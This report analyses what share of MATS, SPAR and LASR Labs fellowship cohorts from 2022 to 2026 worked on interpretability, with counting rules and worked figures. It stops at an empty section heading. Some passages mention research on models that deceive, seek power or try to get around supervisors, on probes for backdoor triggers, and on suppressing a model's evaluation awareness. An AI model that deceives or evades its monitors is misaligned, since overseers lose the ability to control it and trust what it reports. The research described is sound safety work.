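# How much of each AI safety fellowship cohort worked on interpretability, 2022 to 2026

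## The fellowships and how their research topics are set

AI safety fellowships are short research programs for people who are new to AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Each fellow spends a few months on a research project under an experienced researcher, the mentor. Some of these projects are in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained AI models and how it explains what they do. This report covers the share of each cohort (all the fellows of one program in one season) that worked on interpretability from 2022 to 2026. The share was near half in one early 2024 cohort of the program MATS, which reported that interpretability featured in 52% of its fellows' presentations. Fewer figures are available for later cohorts, and they depend heavily on what counts as interpretability.

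### MATS, SPAR and LASR Labs

MATS is a fellowship program in Berkeley, California, and London. Its initials used to stand for ML (machine learning) Alignment & Theory Scholars, but according to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, they now stand for Machine Alignment Transparency and Security. Fellows work 40 hours a week for 10 to 12 weeks, normally in person, though MATS allows remote work case by case. They can then apply for a 6- to 12-month extension, and in recent cohorts about 80% of those who applied got one.

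Kidd, Warlop and ozhang (2022), in *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022*, announced the program's second round that April, which puts the first no later than early 2022. The fourth, in summer 2023, had 60 fellows and 15 mentors, as Rocket, Gil and colleagues report in *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (2023). For summer 2026 MATS planned on 120 fellows and 100 mentors, its largest cohort to that point. It has also moved to three cohorts a year, and it scheduled its first autumn cohort for September 28 to December 4, 2026. MATS's *Autumn 2026* page has the dates and the streams for that one, but no headcount. (A stream is a mentor or group of mentors together with the fellows they supervise.)

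SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is part-time and remote. A student group at UC Berkeley started it in spring 2023 with 12 researchers and 38 participants. Fellows, whom SPAR calls mentees, work 5 to 20 hours a week for three months, which is between an eighth and half of a MATS fellow's weekly hours. Kairos now runs the program, which had 309 fellows on 80 projects in fall 2025, or about four per project. In September 2026, Kairos (2026) expected to accept well over 500 fellows from 6,000 applications for the round then starting.

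LASR Labs (London AI Safety Research Labs), formerly AI Safety Hub Labs, is much smaller. It runs full-time and in person in London for 13 weeks. Fellows work in teams of three or four under one supervisor, and every team writes a paper. LASR Labs had five teams in 2023 and produced five papers in 2024. If the teams were the usual size, it had 15 to 20 fellows each year. Its next cohort starts on January 11, 2027.

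### How a fellow comes to a topic

Usually, the program picks the mentors and the mentors pick the fellows. The mentor then assigns the project, shapes it with the fellow, or approves what the fellow proposes. The choice of mentors and the number of places each one gets largely determine the cohort's mix of topics before the fellows arrive.

MATS shows how much the early choice of mentors can matter. Its published retrospective on the winter 2023–24 cohort listed plans for an advisory board to select mentors and a shift in research focus. For the winter 2024–25 cohort, MATS had far more would-be mentors than it could use. The 87 people who applied to mentor hoped to take about 223 fellows in total, but MATS expected to accept 80 fellows.

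To choose among the applicants, MATS listed roughly 100 possible advisers, invited about 30 and ended up with the 12 who were available. They came from AI safety nonprofits, the safety teams of large AI companies, policy think tanks and grantmakers. Most rated only the applicants whose fields they knew. All but one application had at least three reviewers, and the median was four.

As a rule of thumb, MATS then accepted applicants with an average rating of at least 7 out of 10, and picked some rated between 5 and 7 who would widen the range of research. For certain neglected areas, it paid special attention to specialist advisers. The advisers also recommended how many fellows each mentor should have. MATS set the number based on those recommendations and the ratings, and for returning mentors it also considered the opinions of past fellows and its own research managers.

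Interpretability researchers made up a smaller share of the accepted mentors than of the applicants, while people who worked on evaluations or on oversight and control made up a larger share. The allotment of places then slightly offset this change, making interpretability's share of the fellows somewhat higher than its share of the mentors. Counting mentors and counting fellows can therefore produce different shares for the same cohort, even when everyone agrees on the labels.

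A single mentor can have considerable influence in this arrangement. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability stream, had worked with about 60 MATS fellows by the summer of 2026. MATS reported 631 alumni around the same time, so roughly one MATS fellow in ten has worked with him.

Fellows influence their research topics mostly by choosing where to apply. MATS screens applicants centrally, and those who pass choose among streams whose agendas they can read beforehand. Mentors review the applications to their own streams, often with interviews and work tests, and rank the people they want. MATS then matches applicants with mentors using both groups' rankings.

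How much freedom fellows have after that varies by stream. In the summer 2026 program, the mentors of a cybersecurity benchmarks stream assigned the direction and left the tactics to the fellows. A mentor in agent foundations (a branch of theory) planned to discuss possible topics and settle on one by the second week. In the autumn, one biosecurity mentor gave fellows wide latitude to scope their own project if the mentor agreed it was useful and viable.

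In the stream that Anthropic's researchers lead, fellows' topics are especially hard to infer from the list of mentors. The stream covers AI control, oversight, model internals, security and the welfare of AI models. At the start of the program, researchers pitch projects to the fellows, who get about a week to try some out before they submit their preferences. Fellows are assigned to projects in the second week, and the researcher who pitched the project becomes their primary mentor. The stream's description doesn't show how many fellows will study model internals.

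At SPAR, mentors submit project proposals, SPAR decides which to accept, and fellows then apply to work on a particular project. SPAR generally looks for mentors with the research experience of a late-stage PhD student or a MATS fellow. Senior researchers may propose anything within SPAR's focus areas, while junior graduate students and MATS fellows must stay close to their existing work. Each mentor alone decides which fellows to take, if any, and mentors have had complete freedom over how many to take since SPAR's early days. The list of accepted projects therefore shows which topics were on offer, but the number of fellows may vary widely between projects.

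LASR Labs admits fellows before matching them to projects, based on a skills assessment and an interview. Fellows spend "week 0" examining a handful of possible projects, then state their preferences, and LASR Labs sorts them into teams. Once the program has begun, they have more choice than most SPAR or MATS fellows, though only from a short list.

### What the topics are

One example of interpretability work is a project that Dawn Song and Yiyou Sun of UC Berkeley proposed for SPAR's spring 2026 round. It aims to detect deception and power-seeking in an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by taking actions, from the model's activations. These are the long lists of numbers that each layer of a language model produces as it processes text. A common method is to record the activations while a model behaves deceptively and while it behaves honestly, then look for a consistent difference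 between the two. That difference is a vector, a list of numbers that a monitor can check new activations against while the model runs. Song and Sun want to map such vectors for several kinds of misbehavior and use them to halt the agent before it acts. SPAR gave the project three topic tags: alignment, AI control and mechanistic interpretability.

Interpretability research explains or uses what happens inside a trained model. It may involve the model's activations, its weights (the numbers it learns in training) or its circuits (groups of components that carry out a computation together). Mechanistic interpretability is the part of this research that tries to reverse-engineer the specific computations a network performs.

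Among the other main categories, evaluations measure what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it could help someone make a weapon. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise AI systems whose work is too long or too difficult for people to check directly. Researchers in AI control design monitoring and restrictions that should work even if a model tries to get around its supervisors. Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical work on questions such as what an agent is and when people could justifiably trust one. Governance research covers the rules and institutions for AI, and the technical systems that would make such rules enforceable.

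Programs define these categories differently and change them over time. In Winter 2024–25, MATS sorted its mentors into five tracks, one of which was interpretability. The seven tracks in MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research*, which apply to the Winter 2027 cohort, include no interpretability track. Most of that work now falls under "Empirical", along with control, scalable oversight, evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model fail). MATS describes this as its largest track and defines it by its method, hands-on machine learning experiments. The theory of mechanistic interpretability falls under the Theory track. A complete list of fellows by track would therefore no longer show how many worked on interpretability.

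### Public records and the interest in the number

Several kinds of public records show what fellows worked on, some more directly than others. Those from MATS come closest to showing how much of a cohort worked on interpretability, but they cover only part of the period. MATS has published retrospectives on some cohorts, with the share of projects or presentations on each topic. It also keeps short pages on past cohorts. The *Summer 2023* page, for instance, gives the number of fellows and mentors and a rough breakdown of projects by area.

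Mentor lists are easier to find. MATS has a public directory of mentors with their biographies, and its stream pages describe what each mentor wants to work on. Some of the pages also have topic labels, which can cover a wide range for a single mentor. Jacob Steinhardt, who runs the AI research organization Transluce, has five, including interpretability, forecasting and AI control. These lists show what mentors are interested in, but not which of those interests a given fellow took up.

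SPAR publishes project catalogues, which list the projects in a round with their tags. The spring 2026 catalogue has 137 entries. The catalogues give more detail than a list of mentors, but they describe planned projects, which may change.

Papers are the best evidence of what fellows worked on, but they are slow to appear and give an incomplete record. MATS counts a little over 215 publications and 631 alumni. Many papers have several fellows as authors, but a tally of papers probably still misses some people whose projects didn't produce one. This is less of a problem for LASR Labs, where every team aims to write a paper.

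People want to know what share of fellows worked on interpretability because these programs supply many of the field's new researchers. MATS reports that 75% of the alumni who finished before 2026 now work in AI safety or security, and LASR Labs reports 90% for its earlier cohorts. Kairos made a conservative search and found around 80 people who had taken full-time jobs at core AI safety organizations after one of its programs, the largest of which is SPAR. The three figures are not comparable, since each organization chose which jobs to include, but together they amount to several hundred people. Fellows may also keep working on their fellowship topic for a while. LASR Labs says that many of its alumni have gone on working with their supervisors, and SPAR says that many of its mentors invite fellows back for further projects or hire them.

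MATS reported that about a third of its Summer 2023 projects involved evaluations or demonstrations and a fifth involved mechanistic interpretability. One reader objected that this mix was a poor way to pursue a broad portfolio, and worried that the program favored work with quick, legible results over more speculative and neglected agendas. MATS disagreed, replying that it was then mainly a program for "prosaic" alignment, which means making AI systems safe on the assumption that they will resemble the ones people already build.

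## Choosing a definition of interpretability and a unit to count

Interpretability's share of a cohort depends largely on which projects count as interpretability and on the unit counted, which could be projects, mentors, fellows, talks or papers.

### Where researchers draw the line

Interpretability researchers disagree about the boundaries of their field, and much of the disagreement is about the word "mechanistic". In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) describe four uses of the word. The narrowest technical sense requires a causal claim about how the model works. A broader technical sense covers any exploration of a model's internals. The word can also refer to a particular movement of researchers, or to the entire field of interpretability. A mentor who lists "mechanistic interpretability" as an interest could mean any of the four.

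*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines mechanistic interpretability very strictly. An explanation counts as mechanistic only if it is about the neural network itself and not the system around it, refers to real entities inside the model, makes testable predictions, and traces a step-by-step causal chain. A companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), spells out these four conditions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use this definition to separate mechanistic interpretability from concept-based interpretability, in which researchers look for human concepts, such as deception, in a model's activations.

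The survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, has only two criteria for a mechanistic analysis. It must engage with the model's internals, and it must use interventions to support claims about cause and effect. An intervention here means changing something inside the model, such as by switching off a component, and seeing what happens to the output.

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual list of research agendas and papers with about 800 links, uses a much wider definition. It treats interpretability as the same thing as "white-box safety" and includes under that heading reverse engineering, lie detectors, activation steering, data attribution and studies of how models develop during training. Arb Research admits that the section "isn't very conceptually clean".

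The field's outer boundary is just as uncertain. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used language models to sort 69,290 conference papers according to written definitions. It classified interpretability research as AI safety if the research gave general insight into how models represent things or reason, even if the model was a toy. It put explanations meant for people affected by an AI system under AI ethics, and after-the-fact explanations of narrow or deployed models under reliability. Of 344 papers that Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller had labeled explainability in an earlier classification, these rules put 19% under safety and 45% under reliability.

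### A rule with a narrow and a broad count

Given this much disagreement, it makes sense to report two counts. Two questions are enough to sort most projects:

1. Does the project examine or deliberately change particular parts of a model's internals, such as its activations, weights or circuits?
2. Is its main aim to understand those internals?

A project with two yeses goes into both the narrow count and the broad count. If only the first answer is yes, the project uses internals as a tool for something else and goes into the broad count only. If the first answer is no, the project goes into neither. Ordinary fine-tuning, which means training a model further on new examples, gets a no on the first question because it changes the weights without requiring the researcher to look at what changed. When a description mentions internals but leaves the aim unclear, the project goes into the broad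 count only.

Unlike Barez and colleagues' definition, this rule does not require causal claims. Public records of fellowship projects are often short descriptions that mentors wrote before the work began. These rarely show whether anyone tested a causal claim, so a coder applying the stricter definitions would mostly be guessing. Without that requirement, even the narrow count includes more than mechanistic interpretability in the strict sense.

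The table gives the rulings on six kinds of project that are hard to place.

| Kind of project | Narrow count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probes used as monitors | No | Yes |
| Steering vectors used to control behavior | No | Yes |
| Representation engineering | Only if the main aim is to understand the representations | Yes |
| Developmental interpretability | Yes | Yes |
| Studies of chain-of-thought text | No | No |
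| Data attribution | No | Only if it involves internal features |

A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to predict some property, such as whether the model is lying. A successful probe shows only that the activations contain the information, which the model may not be using. Barez and colleagues describe probes that scored above 99% on a standard measure of detection when predicting whether a hidden trigger had set off a model's bad behavior, but detecting the behavior didn't remove it. People who build a probe as a monitor will judge it by how much it catches, so understanding the model isn't their main aim. Probing still belongs in the broad count because it requires access to the activations and gives fellows practice with many of the tools used in other interpretability work.

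By this rule, Song and Sun's proposed SPAR project goes into the broad count only, because its purpose is to halt a misbehaving agent, although SPAR tagged it as mechanistic interpretability. A project that used probes to find where a model stores facts would go into both counts.

**Steering vectors and representation engineering.** With a steering vector, the researcher changes a model's activations instead of just reading them. The vector is often a difference between two sets of activations, like those in Song and Sun's project, and the researcher adds a multiple of it to the activations while the model runs. Barez and colleagues say steering can be used to control a model or to test whether a representation influences its behavior. A project that uses steering for control belongs only in the broad count, while one built around testing a representation can qualify for both counts.

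Anthropic's researchers, for example, used a steering vector to suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness that it was being evaluated. They could do this without fully explaining how that awareness worked, so the project would count only under the broad definition of interpretability. The word "steering" isn't enough to classify a project, however. Some methods of that name change the probabilities of the model's next words without changing its activations, and Arb Research lists steering under both black-box and white-box safety.

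The same distinction applies to representation engineering, the wider family of methods that change activations directly, of which steering is the best known. A team that manipulates a model's tendency to refuse requests is trying to understand internals if the goal is to learn how the model represents refusal, but not if the goal is only to get fewer refusals.

Researchers in **developmental interpretability** study how structures form inside a model during training, often by comparing copies saved at different stages. One tool, the local learning coefficient, estimates a model's effective complexity from how its error changes when its weights shift slightly. That number doesn't trace a causal chain, so a strict reader of Ayonrinde and Jaburi might exclude such work. The case for including it is that it aims to explain scientifically what the model has learned, using evidence from the weights.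 A project that tracked only test scores during training would fail the first question.

**Chain-of-thought text.** A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. Researchers who monitor it often share interpretability researchers' goal of knowing what a model is doing before it does harm. But the text is an output, and it may not reflect the computation that produced the answer. Arb Research puts this work under black-box safety and contrasts it with "studying the actual internal states". A project that checked the written reasoning against the activations would pass the first question and could go in either count.

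**Data attribution** means trying to trace a model's behavior back to particular training examples. Arb Research includes it in interpretability. Barez and colleagues say that it fails their two criteria, though they give it a chapter because researchers increasingly combine it with work on internals. Some tools only search the training data for passages that match the model's output, without looking inside the model. Others calculate how each example changed the weights. Excluding these is more debatable, but their result is still a ranking of training examples, which reveals little about how the model works. Recent methods that link training data to features inside the model do pass the first question.

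The rulings on work that uses model internals as a tool probably matter most. Arb Research lists 12 outputs under data attribution, but 37 under lie detectors, concept monitoring and activation engineering combined, with some papers appearing more than once. A narrow count would exclude most of those 37. Two coders will disagree about some projects even with a written rule.

### What each unit measures

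A cohort is a group of people, so fellows are the natural unit to count. The share of fellows who spent the program on interpretability is also what most people want to know about a training program. But programs seldom publish a full list of who worked on what, and fellows can change topics or split their time between two projects.

Mentors are easier to count because programs announce them in advance. The share of mentors who work on interpretability shows what kinds of supervision a program offered, but it gives a mentor with one fellow the same weight as a mentor with eight. Mentors with several interests are also hard to classify. Jacob Steinhardt, for example, has five topic labels at MATS.

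Even a mentor with a single label may supervise work outside it. Neel Nanda, whose MATS stream is in interpretability, is the lead author of a 2025 case for "pragmatic interpretability". Barez and colleagues describe this approach as choosing whichever methods seem most useful for making future AI safe, even if they don't involve the model's internals. Its techniques include prompting and reading the model's written reasoning. A fellow in an interpretability stream could do a project that belongs in neither count.

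The share of projects shows which research questions a program took on, but it gives a solo project the same weight as a team of six. A count based on proposals may also include projects that never found fellows or that changed direction after they started.

Talks come near the end of a program, so they are better evidence of what fellows did. The 52% that MATS reported for its early 2024 cohort is a share of talks, which would equal the share of fellows only if everyone gave exactly one. The figure counts talks that "featured" interpretability, so some of them may have been mainly about something else.

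Counting papers misses some projects, lags behind the research, and gives extra weight to projects that produce several papers. Research areas also differ in how many papers they produce per person. Arb Research lists 44 outputs for sparse coding, which breaks activations down into simpler features, and estimates that 50 to 100 full-time equivalents work on it. For reverse engineering, it lists only 33 outputs but estimates 100 to 200 full-time equivalents. The staffing estimates are rough, because Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry, but they suggest that counting papers could easily rank topics in the wrong order.

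### The formula and the labels

The same formula works for every unit:

share = Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The sums run over all the items on the list. For each item i, xᵢ is 1 if the item is interpretability and 0 if it isn't, and wᵢ is the item's weight. The result is the share of projects if every project has a weight of 1, or the share of fellows if each project's weight is the number of fellows on it. A fellow who divides their time equally between two projects adds one half to the weight of each, and so still counts once.

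Items that nobody can classify should stay in the denominator. Suppose that 4 of 10 fellows worked on interpretability, 4 worked on other things, and the records don't show what the remaining 2 did. The share is between 40% and 60%. Dropping the 2 unknown fellows gives 4 out of 8, or 50%, but that is right only if half of them also worked on interpretability.

Many projects have more than one topic, and there are three common ways to deal with this. Song and Sun's project, with its three tags, comes out differently under each:

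- In **single-label coding**, each item gets one main topic. A coder who decided that this project was mainly about control would set x to 0.
- In **multi-label coding**, an item counts in full under every topic it has, so x is 1.
- In **fractional coding**, the topics share the item between them. With three tags and equal shares, x is ⅓.

Single-label shares add up to 100% if every item gets a label, but multi-label shares can add up to far more, because one item can count in several numerators but only once in the denominator. The total is 100% times the average number of labels per item. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, gave each paper in their study up to three categories of risk or mitigation, so their shares could add up to as much as 300%.

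Silva and Oduro coded 2,182 safety papers both by main topic and by method and kind of evidence. Interpretability was the main topic of 761 papers, or 34.9%. Papers could have several labels for method and evidence, and 93.8% used automated metrics, 37.6% analyzed model internals and 21.4% designed attacks on models. The shares for interpretability as a topic and internals as a method happen to be close, but they measure different things. The first corresponds roughly to the narrow count of fellowship projects, which depends on a project's main aim, and the second to the broad count, which includes any project that works with internals.

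Fractional coding keeps the total at 100% without having to choose a main topic for each project, but the result then depends on how many tags mentors add. A project tagged "control" and "interpretability" contributes one half to interpretability. If the mentor adds "alignment", which could describe almost any project in the catalogue, the contribution falls to a third even though the research is the same.

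### An invented cohort

Imagine a program with four mentors, five projects and ten fellows, each of whom works on one project.

| Mentor | Project | Fellows | Narrow x | Broad x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | How a model does arithmetic | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| A | How a model represents places | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | A probe that flags deception | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| C | A test of a model's hacking skills | 1 | 0 | 0 |
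| D | Rules for reporting AI accidents | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Weighting each project by its number of fellows gives a narrow share of (4×1 + 2×1 + 2×0 + 1×0 + 1×0) / 10, or 60%. Weighting all projects equally gives 2 out of 5, or 40%. If a mentor counts when at least one of their projects does, the share of mentors is 1 out of 4, or 25%. The broad count raises all three figures.

| Unit | Narrow share | Broad share |
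|---|---|---|
| Mentors | 1 of 4 (25%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| Projects | 2 of 5 (40%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Fellows | 6 of 10 (60%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |

The program could truthfully report any figure from 25% to 80% for the same ten people. With fractional coding, if the deception probe counted as half interpretability and half control, the share of fellows would be 70%. Counting papers might also change the result. If the arithmetic team never finished its paper and every other team published one, the share of papers under the narrow definition would be 1 out of 4.

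Counting mentors gives the lowest share here because the interpretability mentor took the most fellows. If mentor A had taken only one fellow and the others had taken three each, the order would be reversed. The share also depends on the unit in real cohorts, such as MATS's in winter 2024–25. These differences are especially misleading in comparisons over time. A program that reported the share of fellows working on interpretability as 60% one year, and the share of projects as 40% the next, would appear to be moving away from interpretability even if the two cohorts were identical.

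### What a published share should state

At a minimum, a published share should come with five pieces of information.

- **The definition.** Readers need to know whether projects that only use internals as a tool are included, and how the coder ruled on the hard cases.
- **The unit.** "Half the program" could mean half the mentors or half the fellows.
- **The denominator.** The 761 interpretability papers in Silva and Oduro's data are 34.9% of the safety papers but only 1.1% of all the papers in the study. The size of the denominator matters for trends too. Work on interpretability and understanding fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, but because the number of safety papers grew from 34 to 1,282, it went from about 19 papers to over 400.
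- **The date of the list.** Programs add mentors, withdraw projects and rewrite descriptions, so a catalogue from before the start of a round may differ from one at the end. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, for example, give July 9, 2025 as the date of their collection.
- **The treatment of overlaps.** This covers items with several labels, fellows with two projects and projects with two mentors.

For the invented cohort, one sentence would be enough: "Six of the 10 fellows (60%) on the program's March 1 project list worked on a project whose main aim was to understand model internals, with each project coded under one main aim and each fellow counted once."

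## Reading the figures MATS published for 2023 and early 2024

MATS published topic breakdowns for two cohorts, summer 2023 and winter 2023–24. Both omit information needed to interpret the shares, such as the number of talks or the rule for sorting them by topic. They still give a fairly good estimate of interpretability's share for the winter cohort and a rough one for the summer cohort.

### Summer 2023

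MATS had 60 fellows in summer 2023. According to its retrospective, about a third of the final projects involved evaluations or demonstrations of a model doing something dangerous, and a fifth involved mechanistic interpretability.

These are shares of projects, and the text of the retrospective doesn't give the number of projects. If each fellow worked alone on one project, a fifth of the projects would mean 12 people.

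Some projects fell into more than one category, so the share involving mechanistic interpretability, evaluations or demonstrations was between a third and 53%. It was 53% if no mechanistic interpretability project also involved an evaluation or a demonstration, and a third if all of them did.

A fifth is probably too low for interpretability as a whole. Ryan Kidd, co-director of MATS, wrote in a comment that the cohort's work included activation engineering (steering vectors and similar methods). Those projects belong in the broad count whatever their aim. MATS didn't say whether it had labeled them mechanistic interpretability, and it gave no figure for interpretability of all kinds.

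### Winter 2023–24

The next cohort had 63 fellows and ran from January 8 to March 15, 2024. The entire first day of its two-day symposium was devoted to interpretability. In its May 2024 retrospective, MATS reported that 52% of presentations featured interpretability and 37% featured mechanistic interpretability.

Kidd gave a different kind of figure in the comments, listing the percentage of fellows in each research area while explaining why so many wanted to work at large AI companies. The table's headcounts are calculated from those percentages.

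| Research area | Share of fellows | Approximate number out of 63 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 44% | 28 |
| Evaluations and demonstrations | 18% | 11 or 12 |
| Oversight and control | 17% | 11 |
| Agent foundations | 8% | 5 |
| Formal verification | 3% | 2 |
| Not listed | 10% | 6 |

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification. The five areas add up to 90%, which leaves out about six fellows. Kidd probably didn't mean the list to be complete, since he ended a shorter version with "etc." Some of the six may have worked on cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems can cooperate with each other and with people. MATS lists it as one of the cohort's ten research agendas, but it doesn't clearly fit any of Kidd's five areas. The six fellows probably didn't work on interpretability, because Kidd would have counted them there.

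Out of 63 fellows, 28 is the only whole number that rounds to 44%, but no whole number rounds to 18%, since 11 fellows would be 17% and 12 would be 19%. Kidd may have divided a fellow between two areas or used a slightly different total. A total of 66, for example, would fit all five percentages and put 29 people in interpretability. The estimate of 28 is therefore accurate to within about one person, if Kidd sorted the fellows correctly.

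More than a third of those 28 fellows probably came from Neel Nanda's stream, which had ten fellows that winter, many more than most mentors had. If all ten worked on interpretability, the other mentors had 18 interpretability fellows out of 53, or 34%, and Nanda's stream raised the cohort's share by about ten percentage points.

The interpretability share also depends on how you count Nanda's stream. He took 30 people into a month of remote training in late 2023, then chose ten of them for the main program, largely on the basis of a two-week research sprint. The 63 fellows include only those ten. Adding the other 20 would bring interpretability to 48 out of 83, or 58%. It makes sense to leave them out because they spent only a few weeks in the program, but a count of everyone MATS trained in interpretability would include them.

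### How 52%, 44% and 37% can all be right

Interpretability featured in 52% of talks, including the 37% that featured mechanistic interpretability. The other 15% of talks featured some other kind of interpretability. Many of these were probably about concept-based interpretability, which MATS lists as another of the cohort's agendas.

The difference between 52% of talks and 44% of fellows could have several causes. For example, a fellow who built a monitor from linear probes might count under oversight and control in Kidd's list but give a talk that featured interpretability. Kidd's percentages add up to less than 100%, which suggests that he gave each fellow one main area.

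Some fellows may also have given no talk. If most of those fellows worked on other topics, interpretability would make up a larger share of the talks than of the cohort.

The retrospective's text doesn't include the number of talks, so readers can't tell how much each explanation contributed. Either would be enough by itself, as these two invented cases show.

| | Everyone gives a talk | Nine fellows outside interpretability give no talk |
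|---|---|---|
| Talks | 63 | 54 |
| Talks featuring interpretability | 33 (52%) | 28 (52%) |
| Talks featuring mechanistic interpretability | 23 (37%) | 20 (37%) |
| Fellows mainly in interpretability | 28 of 63 (44%) | 28 of 63 (44%) |

In the left-hand case, five fellows from other areas gave talks that featured interpretability. In the right-hand case, only fellows who mainly worked on interpretability did.

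Joint talks could also have affected the shares, but probably in the opposite direction. Nanda's fellows worked in pairs during their research sprint, and the pairs he accepted continued their projects in the main program. If each pair gave one talk, his ten fellows gave five talks. That would make interpretability's share of talks smaller than its share of fellows, unless teams in other areas shared talks just as often.

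The 44% figure is the best of the three for the share of fellows because it is the only one that counts people. It doesn't exactly match either the narrow or the broad count. One mentor whom MATS had listed under interpretability for the following cohort commented that they and another mentor, Stephen Casper, weren't focused on it "in any narrow sense", but that everyone in the category at least worked on model internals. If Kidd used the category the same way for the winter cohort, the 28 fellows he counted included some who used internals mainly as a tool. They probably didn't include everyone who did, since he may have put some of them under oversight and control.

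MATS published figures for both cohorts only for mechanistic interpretability, which accounted for 20% of projects in summer 2023 and 37% of talks the following winter. If each fellow had one project and gave one talk, that would be a rise from 12 of 60 fellows to 23 of 63. Comparing the summer's 20% with the winter's 52% would exaggerate the increase, because the 52% covers all of interpretability.

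### Allowing for fellows who gave no talk

MATS noted that not every fellow's work appeared at the summer 2023 symposium. The missing fellows still belong in the denominator, as do projects that nobody can classify. Because some of them may have worked on interpretability, the cohort's interpretability share can only be given as a range.

Suppose that a cohort has N fellows, that m of them gave no talk, and that x of the others gave a talk on interpretability. The share of the whole cohort must then lie in this range:

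x/N ≤ share ≤ (x + m)/N

The range is m/N wide, so each missing fellow widens it by 1/N. The share of talks, x/(N − m), always falls within the range.

MATS published the share of talks that were about interpretability, but not the number of fellows who gave those talks (x). If each speaker gave one talk, x is that share multiplied by the number of speakers, which is the cohort size (N) minus the number of fellows missing from the talks (m). The table calculates x for the winter cohort, where the share was 52%, using several possible values of m.

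| Fellows with no talk (m) | Interpretability talks (x) | Lowest share | Highest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 | 52% | 52% |
| 5 | 30 | 48% | 56% |
| 9 | 28 | 44% | 59% |
| 15 | 25 | 40% | 63% |

The winter cohort had five fully remote fellows, so five might be a reasonable guess for m, though they may well have presented online. The range allows only for missing talks, so if some talks covered interpretability only as a side topic, the share of fellows who mainly worked on it could be below the lower limit. The calculation matters less for this cohort because Kidd counted fellows directly.

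There is no such figure for summer 2023. If all ten remote fellows had missed the symposium, a fifth of the remaining 50 would be ten people, and the share of the cohort in mechanistic interpretability would be between 10/60 and 20/60, or 17% to 33%. The range extends much further above 20% than below it because, when a topic is uncommon among the talks, the missing fellows can raise its share much more than they can lower it.

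Even the top of that range is below the 37% of talks in winter, so missing talks in summer 2023 probably don't explain the whole increase. Missing talks in the winter would make the comparison less certain.

### Twenty mentors or 23

MATS gives two different numbers of mentors for the winter cohort. The summary of its retrospective lists 20, but the section on mentors names 23, seven returning and 16 new. MATS's *Winter 2024* page, which covers the same cohort under a different name, also lists 20 mentors, 16 of them new, which would leave only four returning.

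MATS doesn't explain the difference. It may have counted some teams of mentors as one mentor each, as it did for some statistics on a later cohort. Several of the winter mentors worked as a team from New York University.

The choice between 20 and 23 would affect the percentage of mentors who worked on interpretability. The mentor who commented on the interpretability category thought about eight of the 23 had worked on mechanistic interpretability, which is 35%, while eight of 20 would be 40%. The inconsistency doesn't affect the 44%, because the number of fellows is 63 throughout the retrospective.

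### The dispute over the mix

In the comments under both retrospectives, readers mostly accepted the numbers in the breakdowns but disagreed about whether the mix of topics was good and how much MATS could have done to change it.

The reader who worried in 2023 that MATS was favoring legible work thought the shares should have been much smaller, perhaps half the reported figures or less, especially for evaluations and demonstrations. For mechanistic interpretability, that would mean 10% of projects or fewer.

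Kidd answered that projects which often "touch reality", meaning researchers can test their ideas in experiments, frequently have the highest expected value. He said MATS supported more speculative work partly for its exploration value and partly as a hedge. For example, the summer cohort had included projects in agent foundations and cooperative AI.

He also said that funders' preferences influenced which mentors MATS chose, and that he was looking for other funders so that MATS could support more speculative research. MATS had turned down only about two of the people who offered to mentor that summer. It could have changed the mix by recruiting different people or giving mentors different numbers of places, but not by being much choosier among the volunteers.

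Kidd later told Jacob Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that in its early days MATS had more back-and-forth with its main funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), about what research to support. MATS also built its mentor selection committee from experts the funder consulted. Haimes worried that MATS might be choosing mentors to suit its funding. Kidd denied this and said MATS hadn't consulted the funder on its choices for at least two and a half years. But a committee of the funder's usual advisers might well choose research similar to what the funder would choose, even without consulting it.

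In a survey about a career fair, the three organizations fellows most wanted to see were Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. In the comments on the winter retrospective, Akash, who works in AI policy, doubted that most fellows could do the most good at these organizations. Kidd replied that most of the cohort worked on topics for which the large AI companies had world-leading teams, and gave the 44% for interpretability as an example.

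Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind and said he was "obviously pretty biased", thought the fellows' preferences were reasonable. He considered Anthropic's interpretability team a fantastic option and the teams at DeepMind and OpenAI decent ones. He said he was assuming that fellows wanted to stay in the field they had worked in at MATS, which in his experience was often but not always true.

Akash objected that the fellows' interests partly reflected MATS's own selection of fellows and mentors. He guessed that the process "overweights interpretability and underweights governance + technical governance". For comparison, he mentioned the ERA fellowship, where two-thirds of fellows were going to work on governance or technical governance.

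Kidd responded that MATS had been trying to find governance mentors since winter 2022–23. Two had joined that winter, but neither took any fellows beyond the training phase. For summer 2023, MATS approached seven people, but only one was interested. It had little success the following winter either. It then contacted 25 researchers about the next two cohorts and heard from seven more. By the time of the discussion, it had four governance mentors for summer 2024. Kidd thought other fellowships were already using much of the available talent, and that MATS's association with AI alignment and the Berkeley community might deter some governance researchers.

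This is a good explanation for the lack of governance research, but it doesn't explain why interpretability had more than twice as many fellows as evaluations or oversight and control. MATS was short of money that winter and couldn't give most mentors all the fellows they wanted, so its executive team decided who got the places. The 44% therefore reflects MATS's decisions as well as applicants' interests.

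MATS estimated that there were only about 500 technical AI safety researchers at the time, so its 28 interpretability fellows were equivalent to nearly 6% of that number. It acknowledged that supporting too many mentors with a similar approach could unintentionally steer the whole field.

### The plan to take fewer interpretability mentors

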